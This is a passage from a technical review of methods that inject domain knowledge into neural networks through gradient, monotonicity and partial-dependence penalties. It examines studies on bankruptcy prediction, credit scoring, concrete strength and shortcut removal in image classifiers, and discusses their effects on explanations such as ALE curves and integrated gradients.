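The knowledge term in this formula is linear in the slope and so has no floor, like the term $-\lambda w_1$ in the earlier credit example. Take a network that predicts a credit score with a single slope $w$ on profit. The analysts know that the score should not fall as profit rises, so $k=-1$. Suppose the data fit best at $w=2$, which already obeys the rule. With $\lambda_3=0.4$, training minimises

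$$(w-2)^2-0.4w$$

The minimum is at $w=2.2$, so the saliency of profit rises by 10% even though the knowledge was correct and the network had already learned it. A penalty only on violations, such as $0.4\max(0,-w)$, leaves $w$ at 2.

The table compares these two penalties with a third, the squared violation. It also covers data that break the rule, where the best fit is $w=-1$. In each case, the data term is the squared distance from the best fit.

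| Penalty | Best fit 2, $\lambda=0.4$ | Best fit 2, $\lambda=4$ | Best fit −1, $\lambda=0.4$ | Best fit −1, $\lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $-\lambda w$ | 2.2 | 4 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Violation only, $\lambda\max(0,-w)$ | 2 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Squared violation, $\lambda\max(0,-w)^2$ | 2 | 2 | −0.71 | −0.2 |

The linear penalty pushes equally hard whatever the slope, so a strong one turns a slope of −1 into a slope of 1, although the analysts only ruled out negative values. The violation-only penalty stops pushing once the slope reaches zero. The squared version weakens as the violation shrinks, so in this example it never fully removes the violation, and the analysts have to keep raising $\lambda$ until what remains is negligible.

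After training with a linear penalty, a steeper ALE curve may mean that the network learned a stronger pattern from the data, or only that the penalty rewarded steepness.

Repetto's logistic function does not solve the problem if its argument is the value of the ratio, as in the formula. For a profitable firm whose predicted risk already falls with profit, a steeper slope would still lower the loss. But he writes that the function "penalizes only positive effects above zero" and retains the effects the network has captured correctly. That would be true if $k$'s argument were the slope $s$. The penalty would then be $s/(1+e^{-100s})$, which is almost equal to $s$ for clearly positive slopes, almost zero for clearly negative ones, and never below −0.003, so in practice it would penalise only violations.

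Repetto does not say which version of the penalty produced his results, though he has published the code on GitLab. The formulas in the thesis are not a reliable guide, since it also prints the cross-entropy without its minus sign, and minimising that would make the predictions worse. His results are weak evidence for a penalty with a floor. Without a penalty on the weights, the linear version has no minimum if the network is flexible enough, because the network's output could fall ever more steeply at each training firm and rise again in between. Yet his multilayer perceptrons performed well and consistently without a weight penalty. A linear penalty could also have given these results if training stopped early.

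### The experiment on Polish firms

The data describe 5,910 Polish manufacturers, of which 410 went bankrupt within a year. From 64 financial ratios, Repetto kept six that separated bankrupt from surviving firms well:

| Attribute | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 13 | (gross profit + depreciation) / sales |
| 16 | (gross profit + depreciation) / total liabilities |
| 23 | net profit / sales |
| 24 | gross profit over three years / total assets |
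| 26 | (net profit + depreciation) / total liabilities |
| 27 | operating profit / financial expenses |

According to the thesis, a rise in any of these attributes should lower the risk of bankruptcy. Several of them overlap heavily. Attributes 16 and 26, for example, differ only in whether they use gross or net profit. A constraint can therefore change the slopes a lot without making the fit much worse, as with profit and advertising in the earlier example.

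Repetto measured performance by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the network assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen bankrupt firm than to a randomly chosen surviving one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a network that never predicted bankruptcy would be right for 93% of the firms.

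He tested two architectures, a multilayer perceptron (the standard feed-forward network) and a residual network, which adds shortcuts that carry the input of a block of layers directly to its output. For each architecture, he tried 16 combinations of the factors $\lambda$ on ten bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from the training data. He then trained the network with the best combination on the whole training set and tested it on the remaining quarter of the firms.

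| Test AUROC | Data term only | With knowledge and weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.577 | 0.821 |
| Residual network | 0.582 | 0.518 |

The perceptron's ranking improved from little better than guessing to useful, while the residual network got worse. The factors listed for the residual network's test (0.4, 0.3 and 0.1) do not add up to 1 and are not among the combinations he tried. The 0.4 is probably a misprint for 0.6, which gave the best validation score.

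The perceptron's improvement held when Repetto trained on less data. With 50% to 85% of the firms in the training set, the informed network scored 0.790 to 0.829, while the uninformed one scored 0.505 to 0.646.

The network could reach a high AUROC without learning much from the outcomes, because AUROC depends only on how the network ranks the firms, and Repetto chose ratios that each rank them fairly well. A linear penalty that pushes predicted risk down as each of the six ratios rises could produce a decent ranking almost by itself.

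### The ALE curves before and after

Repetto plotted ALE curves for the perceptron only. In the uninformed network, predicted risk rises with attribute 13 when the ratio is above zero, so a more profitable firm appears more likely to fail. He also counts attributes 16 and 23 among the network's "misbehaviors". Based on the literature, he expects risk to fall as either attribute rises, but he doesn't describe the curves the network produced. He reports that the effects agree with the literature after moderate knowledge injection.

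This is a before-and-after comparison of a gradient-related explanation, and the change is in the direction the theory predicts. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the informed network was trained with $\lambda_2=0.2$ and $\lambda_3=0.3$, and the uninformed one with both set to zero. The curves therefore show the joint effect of knowledge and a penalty on the weights. Weight penalties tend to flatten a network, so the penalty alone could have removed some of the strange slopes.

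The uninformed network is also a poor baseline. Its test AUROC was 0.577, so it had learned very little about which firms fail, and there was no strong reason to expect its curves to make sense. Correcting the curves of an accurate network would be better evidence of what knowledge injection does.

Repetto also did not show how much the curves vary when the same network is trained again. The scores from the smaller training sets suggest the variation could be large. The uninformed network scored 0.646 with 60% of the firms but 0.505 with 55%, a bigger change than five percentage points of data should cause. If its ranking of firms is that unstable, its ALE curves probably are too. Retraining each network many times would show whether the difference between the curves exceeds this variation.

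The plots are hard to read. The axis for attribute 13 extends to about 10,000, but a firm whose gross profit plus depreciation equals its sales has a value of 1. If the axis shows raw values, nearly all firms lie in a thin strip at the left edge, and most of the curve describes a few extreme cases. The vertical axis reaches 0.60 for the uninformed network and 0.70 for the informed one, so at least one ratio seems to have a larger effect after injection. Better predictions or a linear penalty could explain this.

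Repetto also argues that his penalty will affect saliency maps and gradient times input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature values. He writes that his experiment "provides an analysis of such impact", but he reports only ALE curves, so the effect on both methods is an inference from the formula. The inference is reasonable for saliency maps that keep the gradient's sign.

Agreement with the literature also tests whether the network follows the injected knowledge more than whether that knowledge is true, because Repetto took it from the same literature. The thesis lists an expected effect for almost all of the 64 ratios, and some are hard to reconcile. For example, it says that both total liabilities divided by total assets and equity divided by total assets raise the risk of bankruptcy. Since liabilities and equity add up to roughly a firm's total assets, one ratio falls when the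 other rises. Neither ratio is among the six in the main experiment, but a gradient penalty would enforce mistaken knowledge just as readily as correct knowledge, and the ALE curves would appear to confirm it.

### Separating knowledge from weight regularisation

Repetto also trained networks with only one of the added terms, so we can partly separate the effects of the two changes using the validation scores. The table gives the best mean AUROC over the ten bootstrap samples for each kind of loss, with standard errors in brackets.

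| Terms added to the data term | Multilayer perceptron | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.659 (0.018) | 0.506 (0.084) |
| Weight penalty | 0.718 (0.006) | 0.633 (0.018) |
| Knowledge | 0.826 (0.013) | 0.642 (0.074) |
| Both | 0.831 (0.014) | 0.660 (0.088) |

For the perceptron, injecting knowledge alone produces almost all of the improvement. Adding a weight penalty raises the score by only 0.004, much less than one standard error. For the residual network, the standard errors are too large to rank the last three rows, and the best validation score did not carry over to the test set.

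These scores answer the question for accuracy but not for explanations. An ALE plot is missing for the perceptron with $\lambda_2=0$ and $\lambda_3=0.2$, the combination that scored 0.826. Comparing such a plot with the uninformed network's curves would show how knowledge affects explanations without a weight penalty. A plot for the residual network would also be useful, because curves that improved while its accuracy fell would show that the penalty can change explanations without improving predictions.

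The appendix to Repetto's thesis contains two comparisons in which neither network has a weight penalty, so they isolate the effect of the knowledge better than the main experiment does. One uses data from three years before bankruptcy, and the other uses data from one year before, reduced to equal numbers of bankrupt and surviving firms. He prints the curves without discussing them. In the second comparison, the panel for the uninformed network has the same six attributes and axis values as a panel for data from two years before bankruptcy, so he may have printed one plot twice.

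### The same comparison at equal accuracy

Credit scoring offers cleaner comparisons, since lenders have practical reasons to want monotonic models. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) argues that a model which breaks the expected directions cannot give refused applicants reasonable explanations. Its example network uses a penalty that grows until the predicted risk moves in the expected direction for six of the ten features. Unconstrained networks can break these expectations. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018), a network's output rose with the number of months since an applicant last opened an account, where experts expected it to fall. Every explanation method compared, including a gradient-based one, showed this rise.

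Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, trained networks of the same architecture with and without a monotonicity penalty. A neural additive model has a separate small network $f_i$ for each feature and adds up their outputs. For each feature that should raise the risk of default, the penalty is

$$\sum_j\max\Big(0,-\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x}(x_j)\Big)^2$$

where the points $x_j$ are equally spaced over the feature's range. This is the squared violation from the earlier table, so it gives no reward for slopes that are already correct. Chen and Ye increase its weight and retrain the model until the penalty disappears.

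The equally spaced points also cover values that the training data lack. Spacing points this way is practical only because each small network has one input. In an ordinary network with six features, ten points per feature would make a million combinations. The method that Chen and Ye adapt was designed for ordinary networks. It penalises violations at 1,024 random points in each step, then uses an optimisation program to check that no violations remain anywhere.

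Chen and Ye's first dataset covers 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, about 22% of whom defaulted. The most important feature is the repayment status in September 2005, where 2 means a payment two months late. The default rate rises as the status goes from 0 to 3 but falls at 4. Chen and Ye suspect that debt collectors recover some of the oldest debts, and that lenders had already turned away many of the riskiest customers. The unconstrained model learned a similar pattern, and its curve falls once the status passes 2. The curves for two other months fall even more sharply. With the penalty, all the curves for repayment status rise or stay level.

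The AUROC was 78.9% without the penalty and 79.2% with it, so a gap in accuracy cannot explain the change here, though it might in Repetto's study. An ordinary fully connected network also reached 78.9%, so the additive design did not reduce accuracy either.

Because the model is additive, its feature curves determine every gradient-based explanation of its score. Each curve is the feature's ALE curve, up to a constant, and its slope at a cardholder's value is the signed saliency. Integrated gradients from a reference value of 0 equal the difference in the curve's height between 0 and the cardholder's value. The penalty removed two errors from these explanations. Before it was added, the slope was negative for a cardholder three months behind, implying that a longer delay would reduce the risk, and integrated gradients attributed less risk to a four-month delay than to a two-month delay.

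However, the curve for September became almost flat above 2. A penalty on violations stops acting when the slope reaches zero, and a falling curve still fits the data better, so training settles at a slope close to zero. The explanation no longer has the wrong sign, but it now implies that a four-month delay is hardly worse than a two-month delay. Chen and Ye consider this "undoubtedly incorrect in practice" and suggest that lenders might need additional constraints.

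Correcting it would require knowing how steep the curve should be, as well as its direction. Aglietti, Della Santa and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-informed neural networks*, supply this kind of knowledge by training an auxiliary network to represent prior beliefs about the gradient. A term in the loss keeps the main network's input gradient consistent with the auxiliary network. They aim to learn from small datasets, not to improve explanations.

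Chen and Ye's second dataset contains 120,969 borrowers, about 7% of whom defaulted. It records how often each borrower was 30–59, 60–89 or at least 90 days late. The unconstrained model appeared to follow the rule that more late payments mean more risk, so a penalty on individual slopes had little to correct. But the model gave more weight to payments 30–59 days late than to those 60–89 days late. A borrower who had missed one deadline would therefore lower their predicted risk by waiting another month before paying.

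To prevent this, Chen and Ye also penalised the difference between two slopes whenever the shorter delay had the steeper slope. The curves were then in the right order, and the AUROC was 80.0% both with and without the constraints. This knowledge goes beyond the direction of a single feature's effect, since it bears directly on which feature an explanation ranks as more important.

Chen and Ye also calculated each feature's importance from the root mean square of its derivatives over the data, but only for the constrained models, so the effect of the penalty on this measure is unknown. They compared single training runs, so it is also unclear how much the unconstrained curves would change with another random start.

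### What monotonicity guarantees for integrated gradients

Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, asked which attribution methods preserve a model's monotonicity. For integrated gradients, the basic result follows from the same reasoning as for ALE. If the output never falls as a feature rises, the slope for that feature is never negative along the path, so a feature above its reference value never gets a negative attribution.

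A comparison between features survives as well. Suppose one feature always has at least as steep a slope as another, as very late payments should compared with slightly late ones. Dividing each attribution by the distance travelled leaves the average slope along the path, so the more serious feature always gets at least as much credit per unit. Shapley values that replace missing features with reference values do not guarantee this. Chen's example is

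$$f(x_1,x_2)=\log(1+10x_1+9x_2)$$

explained at (4, 1) from the reference (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives about 3.2 and 0.7, or 0.8 per unit of $x_1$ and 0.7 per unit of $x_2$. The Shapley values are about 2.7 and 1.3, which makes a unit of $x_2$ look almost twice as serious although its slope is always smaller.

Integrated gradients can give a feature less attribution when its value rises, even when the model is monotonic. In another of Chen's examples, the function is $x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$, which increases with each feature when both are positive. With $x_2=1$, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 3 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.75, but the attribution of $x_1$ falls from 0.25 to 0.19. This happens because raising $x_1$ changes the integration path, and the slope for $x_1$ is lower along the new path.

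Chen also tested an unconstrained, fully connected network on the borrower data. For a borrower with three payments at least 90 days late and one in each of the shorter categories, integrated gradients gave the most serious category less credit per unit than the 60–89 day category. By the theorem, this proves that the network broke the expected order somewhere. In another violation, adding one more payment 30–59 days late reduced the predicted probability of default by 0.015, yet integrated gradients still gave that feature a positive attribution so, as with ALE, an attribution with the right sign does not prove that a model obeys the rule.

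Chen then applied integrated gradients to a monotonic model that he and Ye had introduced in *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023). This model also relies on penalties. All its attributions had the expected signs and order, and both networks had an AUROC of about 80%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint, because the monotonic model is mostly additive and the unconstrained one is fully connected. Chen also explained predictions for different borrowers with each model, so the study does not show how much the constraint changed any one borrower's explanation.

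## Prescribing a feature's average effect

The penalties in the bankruptcy and credit studies mostly fix the direction of a slope, but engineers may also know the shape of the relationship. Concrete, for example, gains strength roughly with the logarithm of its age, quickly in the first days and then more and more slowly. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) lets users prescribe such a shape for a feature's partial dependence curve, which plots the average prediction against that feature. The training loss includes an explanation penalty, which is a term that depends on the output of an explanation method. This penalty measures the distance between the prescribed curve and the network's own.

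Computing partial dependence takes only predictions, but the slope of the curve is an average of input gradients:

$$\frac{d f_{PD}}{d x_s}(x_s)=\mathbb{E}_{X_c}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_s}(x_s,X_c)\right]$$

*Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) proves that the slope of a feature's average direct effect on a network's output equals the output's average derivative with respect to that feature. The average direct effect is the partial dependence curve shifted by a constant, so prescribing the curve also prescribes the average derivative at each value of the feature.

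### Fitting the network and the curve in turn

Let $g_\phi$ be the prescribed curve, with adjustable numbers $\phi$. For concrete, it is $g_\phi(\text{age})=\phi_0\ln(\text{age})+\phi_1$. Training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f_{PD}(v_j)-g_\phi(v_j)\big)^2$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_m$ are the ages at which training compares the two curves. Users who know $\phi$ can fix it. Otherwise, training estimates it as follows:

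1. Fit $g_\phi$ directly to the measured strengths, ignoring all other features.
2. Train the network on the full loss for 50 passes through the data, keeping $\phi$ fixed.
3. Adjust $\phi$ to bring the prescribed curve closer to the network's current partial dependence.
4. Repeat the last two steps up to a total of 1,000 passes, and keep the network with the lowest prediction error.

Suppose the network's average prediction is 10 at 1 day, 30 at 10 days and 38 at 100 days. The closest logarithmic curve passes through 12, 26 and 40, so the penalty pushes predictions up at 1 and 100 days and down at 10 days. At a given age, the push depends only on the gap between the two curves, so it is the same for every concrete mix.

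Because $\phi_0$ can be zero or negative, the logarithm also allows a flat or falling curve. The user supplies the shape, and the data determine the direction and steepness.

### Constraining seen values or a grid

The comparison points $v_j$ can be the values that occur in the training data or an evenly spaced grid over the feature's whole range. Claes and colleagues tested both options, first on artificial data, where they could compare each network's curve with the true one. The Friedman problem, a standard test, has ten features spread evenly between 0 and 1, five of which have no effect:

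$$y=10\sin(\pi x_0x_1)+20(x_2-0.5)^2+10x_3+5x_4+\text{noise}$$

Networks were trained on 300, 150 or 50 examples, with 10 random initialisations for each size, and tested on 10,000 more. When the joint effect of $x_0$ and $x_1$ was prescribed, the informed networks had lower prediction errors and more accurate partial dependence than the uninformed ones at every training size. Prescribing the effect with the exact formula on a grid covering the whole range of values worked best. With 50 examples, using the grid with estimated parameters worked better than applying the exact formula only at values in the training data, so covering the whole range mattered more than knowing the exact parameters.

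The benefit depended on what the uninformed network had already learned. With 50 examples, its curve for $x_2$ was a straight line instead of a U, and the constraint improved it. But prescribing the linear effects of $x_3$ and $x_4$ changed little, because the uninformed network had already learned them. Its error for these effects was about 0.8, and its error for the others was two to five times as large.

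The product problem is harder, because its features are correlated and their effects multiply:

$$y=15x_0^3\cos(\pi x_0)\,\frac{(x_1-1)^2}{2}+\text{noise}$$

Here a network constrained at the feature values seen in training predicted about as well with 50 examples as a network without the prior knowledge did with 300. Networks constrained on a grid of values did much better. With 50 examples, however, the seen values were too sparse to give an accurate curve of the feature's average effect.

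The explanation can also improve when the predictions barely do. In a test on a swinging pendulum, Claes and colleagues prescribed how its acceleration depends on its angle. With few training trajectories, applying this constraint at angles seen in training made the partial dependence more accurate but hardly improved the forecasts.

They also used two real datasets, with 100, 50 and 25 training examples and 20 random splits. One contains 1,030 measurements of concrete strength. The other covers about a million lakes and other inland waters, whose acidity (pH) the network predicts. They prescribed a logarithmic curve for the effect of the concrete's age on its strength, and another for the effect of the water's alkalinity on its pH. Prediction errors fell on both datasets, most clearly with the smallest training sets. With 100 concrete examples, the uninformed network predicted as well as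 the informed one and learned a logarithmic curve without being given it.

Claes and colleagues show most of these results only as boxplots. Kancheti and colleagues give numbers for similar curves, although they penalise the slope at each training example instead of the average. The table shows the typical distance (root mean square error) between a network's average effect curve and the prescribed one.

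| Prediction and constrained feature | Distance, uninformed | Distance, informed | Accuracy, uninformed | Accuracy, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car mileage: engine displacement | 1.144 | 0.212 | 88.05% | 87.34% |
| House value: number of rooms | 0.994 | 0.036 | 88.2% | 85.3% |
| Income: gender | 0.321 | 0.005 | 80.72% | 81.2% |
| Reoffending: African American | 0.055 | 0.016 | 67.90% | 67.09% |

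The researchers wanted mileage to fall as engine displacement increased, house value to rise with the number of rooms, and gender and race to have no direct effect. They constrained several features at once in each test, so the accuracies reflect all the constraints together.

In the uninformed mileage network, the curve for engine displacement had a correlation of −0.945 with the prescribed curve, so larger engines appeared to improve mileage. In the informed network, the correlation was 0.977. However, the Fréchet score, the study's other distance measure, rose from 0.566 to 1.524, meaning the curve moved further from its target.

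### Beyond the range of the data

Claes and colleagues also removed part of each feature's range from the training data. For concrete, they trained only on samples up to 15 days old and tested on 706 older ones. The uninformed networks and those constrained at seen ages failed to continue the logarithmic curve past 15 days. With 100 training examples, constraining the networks at seen ages reduced the prediction error somewhat, but with fewer examples it gave no benefit or increased the error. Networks constrained on a grid recovered the curve's shape, and their errors were close to those of networks trained on all ages.

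The pattern was the same for alkalinity, where the training data stopped at 250 microequivalents per litre but typical values reach 8,000. Constraining only the values seen in training gave the worst predictions. In the product problem, $x_0$ was restricted to between −1.25 and 1.25 during training. Outside that range, constraining only seen values produced curves very similar to those with no constraint.

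This happens because the penalty changes the explanation only where training applies it. For example, the grid penalty sets the age of the young training samples to 300 days, computes the network's predictions, and pulls their average towards the logarithmic curve. A penalty applied only at seen ages never does this. A correct curve beyond 15 days therefore reflects the user's formula rather than evidence in the training data. The lower errors on older concrete show that the formula was useful.

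Using a grid also requires a good formula. When the researchers removed the Friedman examples with $x_2$ above 0.75 and trained on 50 of the rest, the estimated parameters were poor, and neither the values seen in training nor a grid gave a good curve. The exact formula on a grid gave the most accurate curve, but it was still inaccurate.

Adding a known formula's output to a neural network's does not guarantee the right explanation either. APHYNITY, which the researchers used for comparison, does this, but its partial dependence still diverged from a logarithm for older concrete because the network's contribution could distort the total. The researchers' own earlier method, from *Hybrid additive modeling with partial dependence for supervised regression and dynamical systems* (2023), came closer. It first fits the formula using partial dependence, then trains a network on what the formula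 leaves unexplained. Both methods did best on the Friedman problem, where the effects are additive, but were only slightly better than an uninformed network on the product problem.

### When the knowledge is wrong

To test the effect of mistaken knowledge, Claes and colleagues replaced the sine in the Friedman problem with a sum of waves of the wrong period. The resulting networks still had lower prediction errors and better curves than uninformed networks. This was a mild test, because over the range of $x_0x_1$ the wrong formula can stay within about 0.9 of the true curve, which has a height of 10.

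For concrete, they prescribed a square root instead of a logarithm. Both curves rise ever more slowly, but if they agree at 1 and 15 days, the square root will have risen almost three times as much after a year. With training data from all ages, the networks' partial dependence took on the incorrect square-root shape, and the constraint no longer improved their predictions over those of uninformed networks.

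The results were different when the training data stopped at 15 days. On a grid, the square root gave prediction errors almost as low as the logarithm, and a curve reasonably close to the right one. Using the rough knowledge that concrete keeps getting stronger at a slowing rate worked much better than letting the network extrapolate freely.

Prediction error may not reveal that a prescribed curve is wrong. Kancheti and colleagues generated data in which a feature's true slope was 2, then prescribed slopes from 1 to 3. Accuracy was highest, at 87.60%, with the true slope. Prescribing a slope of 1 halved the feature's apparent effect but lowered accuracy only to 86.95%, almost the same as the uninformed network's 87.00%. On medical data, prescribing a false slope of 3 for race lowered accuracy from 86.27% to 83.40%, which would be easier to notice.

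### Individual slopes and correlated features

Claes and colleagues measured partial dependence and prediction error, but not saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients or ALE. Saliency may not follow the prescribed curve, because individual slopes can deviate from it in opposite directions and cancel out in the average.

The product problem shows how large the difference can be. The average of $(x_1-1)^2/2$ over the data is 0.75, so a network that ignores $x_1$ and computes $0.75\times15x_0^3\cos(\pi x_0)$ has the right partial dependence for $x_0$. At $x_0=1$, its slope is about −34 for every example, while the true slope is 0 when $x_1=1$ and −90 when $x_1=-1$. Within the range of the data, the prediction error would penalize such a network. Outside that range, only the partial dependence penalty applies, and it is the same for this network as for the true function.

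ALE differs from partial dependence here because $x_0$ and $x_1$ are positively correlated. If the features are normally distributed, the true function's ALE curve has a slope of about −59 at $x_0=-1$ and −14 at $x_0=1$, while its partial dependence has a slope of −34 at both. A network that learned the true function perfectly would satisfy the constraint, but its ALE curve would have a different shape from its partial dependence.

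Correlated features also make partial dependence unstable in uninformed networks. Apley trained a network 50 times, each time on a new sample with two nearly equal features. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, and their ALE curves were always close to the truth, but many of their partial dependence curves were badly wrong. A before-and-after comparison of partial dependence therefore needs repeated training runs, which Claes and colleagues provide.

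They suggest that their constraint could help with correlated features by making a network use the constrained feature instead of the others. The earlier credit example, in which profit and advertising are always equal, supports this in principle. Prescribing a flat curve for advertising would select the weights (2, 0), because the penalty also evaluates the network on firms whose profit and advertising differ, and the data contain no such firms.

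However, users must know the feature's own effect, separate from the effects of other features. An analyst who plots credit scores against advertising will see a slope of 2. Prescribing that slope would select the weights (0, 2), which fit the data perfectly but attribute the entire effect to advertising.

A more direct way to constrain individual explanations is to penalise each example's individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how the prediction for that example changes as a single feature varies. Partial dependence is the average of these curves, and the slope of a curve at the example's actual feature value is the example's signed saliency for that feature. *Sensitivity Direction Learning with Neural Networks Using Domain Knowledge* (Wakasugi, 2021) penalises each ICE curve that departs from a prescribed pattern, such as rising, falling or U-shaped.

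In one experiment, Wakasugi trained networks to predict bicycle rentals from data selected so that rentals appeared to fall in warmer weather, although they rise with temperature in the full dataset. Adding a penalty that required a minimum upward slope made the networks' average predictions rise with temperature and reduced the median prediction error on unselected data from 0.908 to 0.510. This improvement may be overstated, because Wakasugi tried 15 minimum slopes and reported the one with the lowest error.

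Another experiment used five features that each equalled the output plus a little noise. Although all five rose with the output, Wakasugi could prescribe that the network's curves rise, fall, bend or stay almost flat, and the network complied. The features were nearly interchangeable, so the network could compensate for an odd response to one through its responses to the others.

Even this penalty does not fully determine saliency. To make a curve rise or fall, Wakasugi fits a straight line to it and constrains the line's slope, so the curve's derivative at the example's actual value can still have the wrong sign.

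## Penalising the explanation itself

Partial dependence steering requires users to know how a feature should affect the output. Often they know only that it should have no effect. In a widely used skin cancer dataset, for example, about half the photographs of benign lesions show a coloured patch on the skin, but none of the photographs of cancers do. A network can therefore learn that a patch means no cancer. This shortcut works on photographs collected in the same way but fails on others.

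A dermatologist can mark the pixels that show a patch, but cannot give the correct gradient for every pixel. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) turned marks like these into a penalty on the network's input gradient.

### The mask and the loss

Users fill in a mask $A$ with one row per training example and one column per feature. If $A_{nd}$ is 1, feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$. If it is 0, the users make no claim. Training then minimises

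$$-\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log p_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

where $p_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the cross-entropy and the last is weight decay. The middle term is a gradient penalty, which training minimises by double backpropagation. Because saliency shows the input gradient, it is also an explanation penalty. Unlike Repetto's linear penalty, it stops acting once the marked slopes are zero.

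Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the slopes of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones. Even an important feature can have a small slope when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large the slope should be.

The penalty adds up the log probabilities of all classes because this gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone. With two classes, the derivative inside the brackets equals

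$$(1-2p_1)\left(\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial z_2}{\partial x}\right)$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the class scores. Adding the same function to both scores changes nothing, so training cannot satisfy the penalty through the loophole described earlier. However, the first factor is zero when the probability is 0.5. If a marked feature changes the score difference with a slope of 2, it adds 3.84 to the penalty at a probability of 0.99 but nothing at 0.5. The penalty therefore overlooks shortcuts in the examples about which the network is least certain.

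Choosing $\lambda_1$ is harder than usual. Engineers normally pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut as the training data, the most accurate model may be one that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy.

### Making a network change its rule

Their first test used images of 5 by 5 pixels that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the corners were marked as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead.

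For 1,000 test images, Ross and colleagues identified the features whose derivatives were at least 67% as large as the image's largest. Almost all of these features were in the corners or the middle of the top row, and a stronger penalty shifted them from the corners to the top row. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, the network used a mixture of both rules. Switching rules required masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them.

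The right mask also reduced the data needed. When it marked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask.

Two other tests added shortcuts to familiar datasets:

- **Decoy MNIST** places a grey square in a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. The network's test accuracy was 96% on the original digits and 55% with the squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored the original accuracy.
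- **Iris-Cancer** combines measurements of a tumour with four measurements of an iris flower, paired so that both predict the class. The network was right 92% of the time, but only 81% when the test data lacked the flower measurements. After training with those measurements marked, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

Ross and colleagues had no expert mask for a fourth dataset, messages from newsgroups on atheism and Christianity. They trained a network, marked the features with the largest gradients, trained another network with that mask, and repeated the process. The most influential words changed from one network to the next but remained mostly plausible. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable. On Decoy MNIST, one round of this procedure restored the original accuracy, although no expert had marked the squares. By the last round, some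 networks were using the squares again.

As in the earlier credit example, the penalty selects among accurate networks with different slopes, whether or not the knowledge in the mask is true.

### Penalising other explanations

Because of saturation, a penalty on the input gradient can miss features that matter. In the earlier example with predicted risk $\max(0,1-x_1-x_2)$, firm B has profit 0.6 and cash 0.7, so both slopes are zero and a penalty on the slope for cash would have no effect there.

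Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, penalise expected gradients instead. This explanation averages integrated gradients over many reference inputs $x'$ from the training data:

$$\text{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the data contain only firm B and firm A, which has profit 0.2 and cash 0.3. On the path from A to B, the slope is −1 for the first 62.5% and zero afterwards, so cash receives −0.4 × 0.625 = −0.25. With firm B as its own reference, cash receives 0. The average is −0.125, which a penalty can act on.

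Integrated gradients normally takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per example, too many to repeat at every training step. For expected gradients, Erion and colleagues draw as few as one reference and one value of $\alpha$ per example, because the errors average out over training.

Their penalties also use another kind of knowledge. Users do not have to mark features as irrelevant, but can specify how the attributions of different features should relate to each other. One penalty gives neighbouring pixels similar attributions, and another concentrates the attributions on a few features. A third gives related genes similar importance:

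$$\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,(\bar\phi_i-\bar\phi_j)^2$$

where $\bar\phi_i$ is the average size of gene $i$'s attribution, and $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the known link between genes $i$ and $j$.

The gene penalty improved predictions of how leukaemia patients' cancer cells respond to drugs. Replacing the known links with random ones removed the benefit, so the improvement came from the biological knowledge, not just from smoothing. Applying the same penalty to plain input gradients gave no significant improvement.

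The pixel penalty made attribution maps visibly smoother on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but lowered test accuracy from 93% to 85%. When the researchers added strong noise to the test images, the informed network was more than twice as accurate as the uninformed one. They had allowed the penalty to reduce accuracy by up to 10%, and when they limited the reduction to 1%, the gain in robustness was modest.

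Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalise explanations produced by contextual decomposition. This method splits each class score into the contribution of a chosen group of features and everything else, carrying both parts forward through the network layer by layer. The penalty is the distance between the group's contribution and a target value, and the target is zero if the group is irrelevant. Because contextual decomposition does not use the input gradient, training does not need double backpropagation.

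On the skin cancer photographs, Rieger and colleagues compared this with Ross's gradient penalty. The table gives results for test images without patches. F1 is high only if a network finds most cancers and raises few false alarms.

| Training | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Uninformed, without the patch images | 0.59 | 0.88 |
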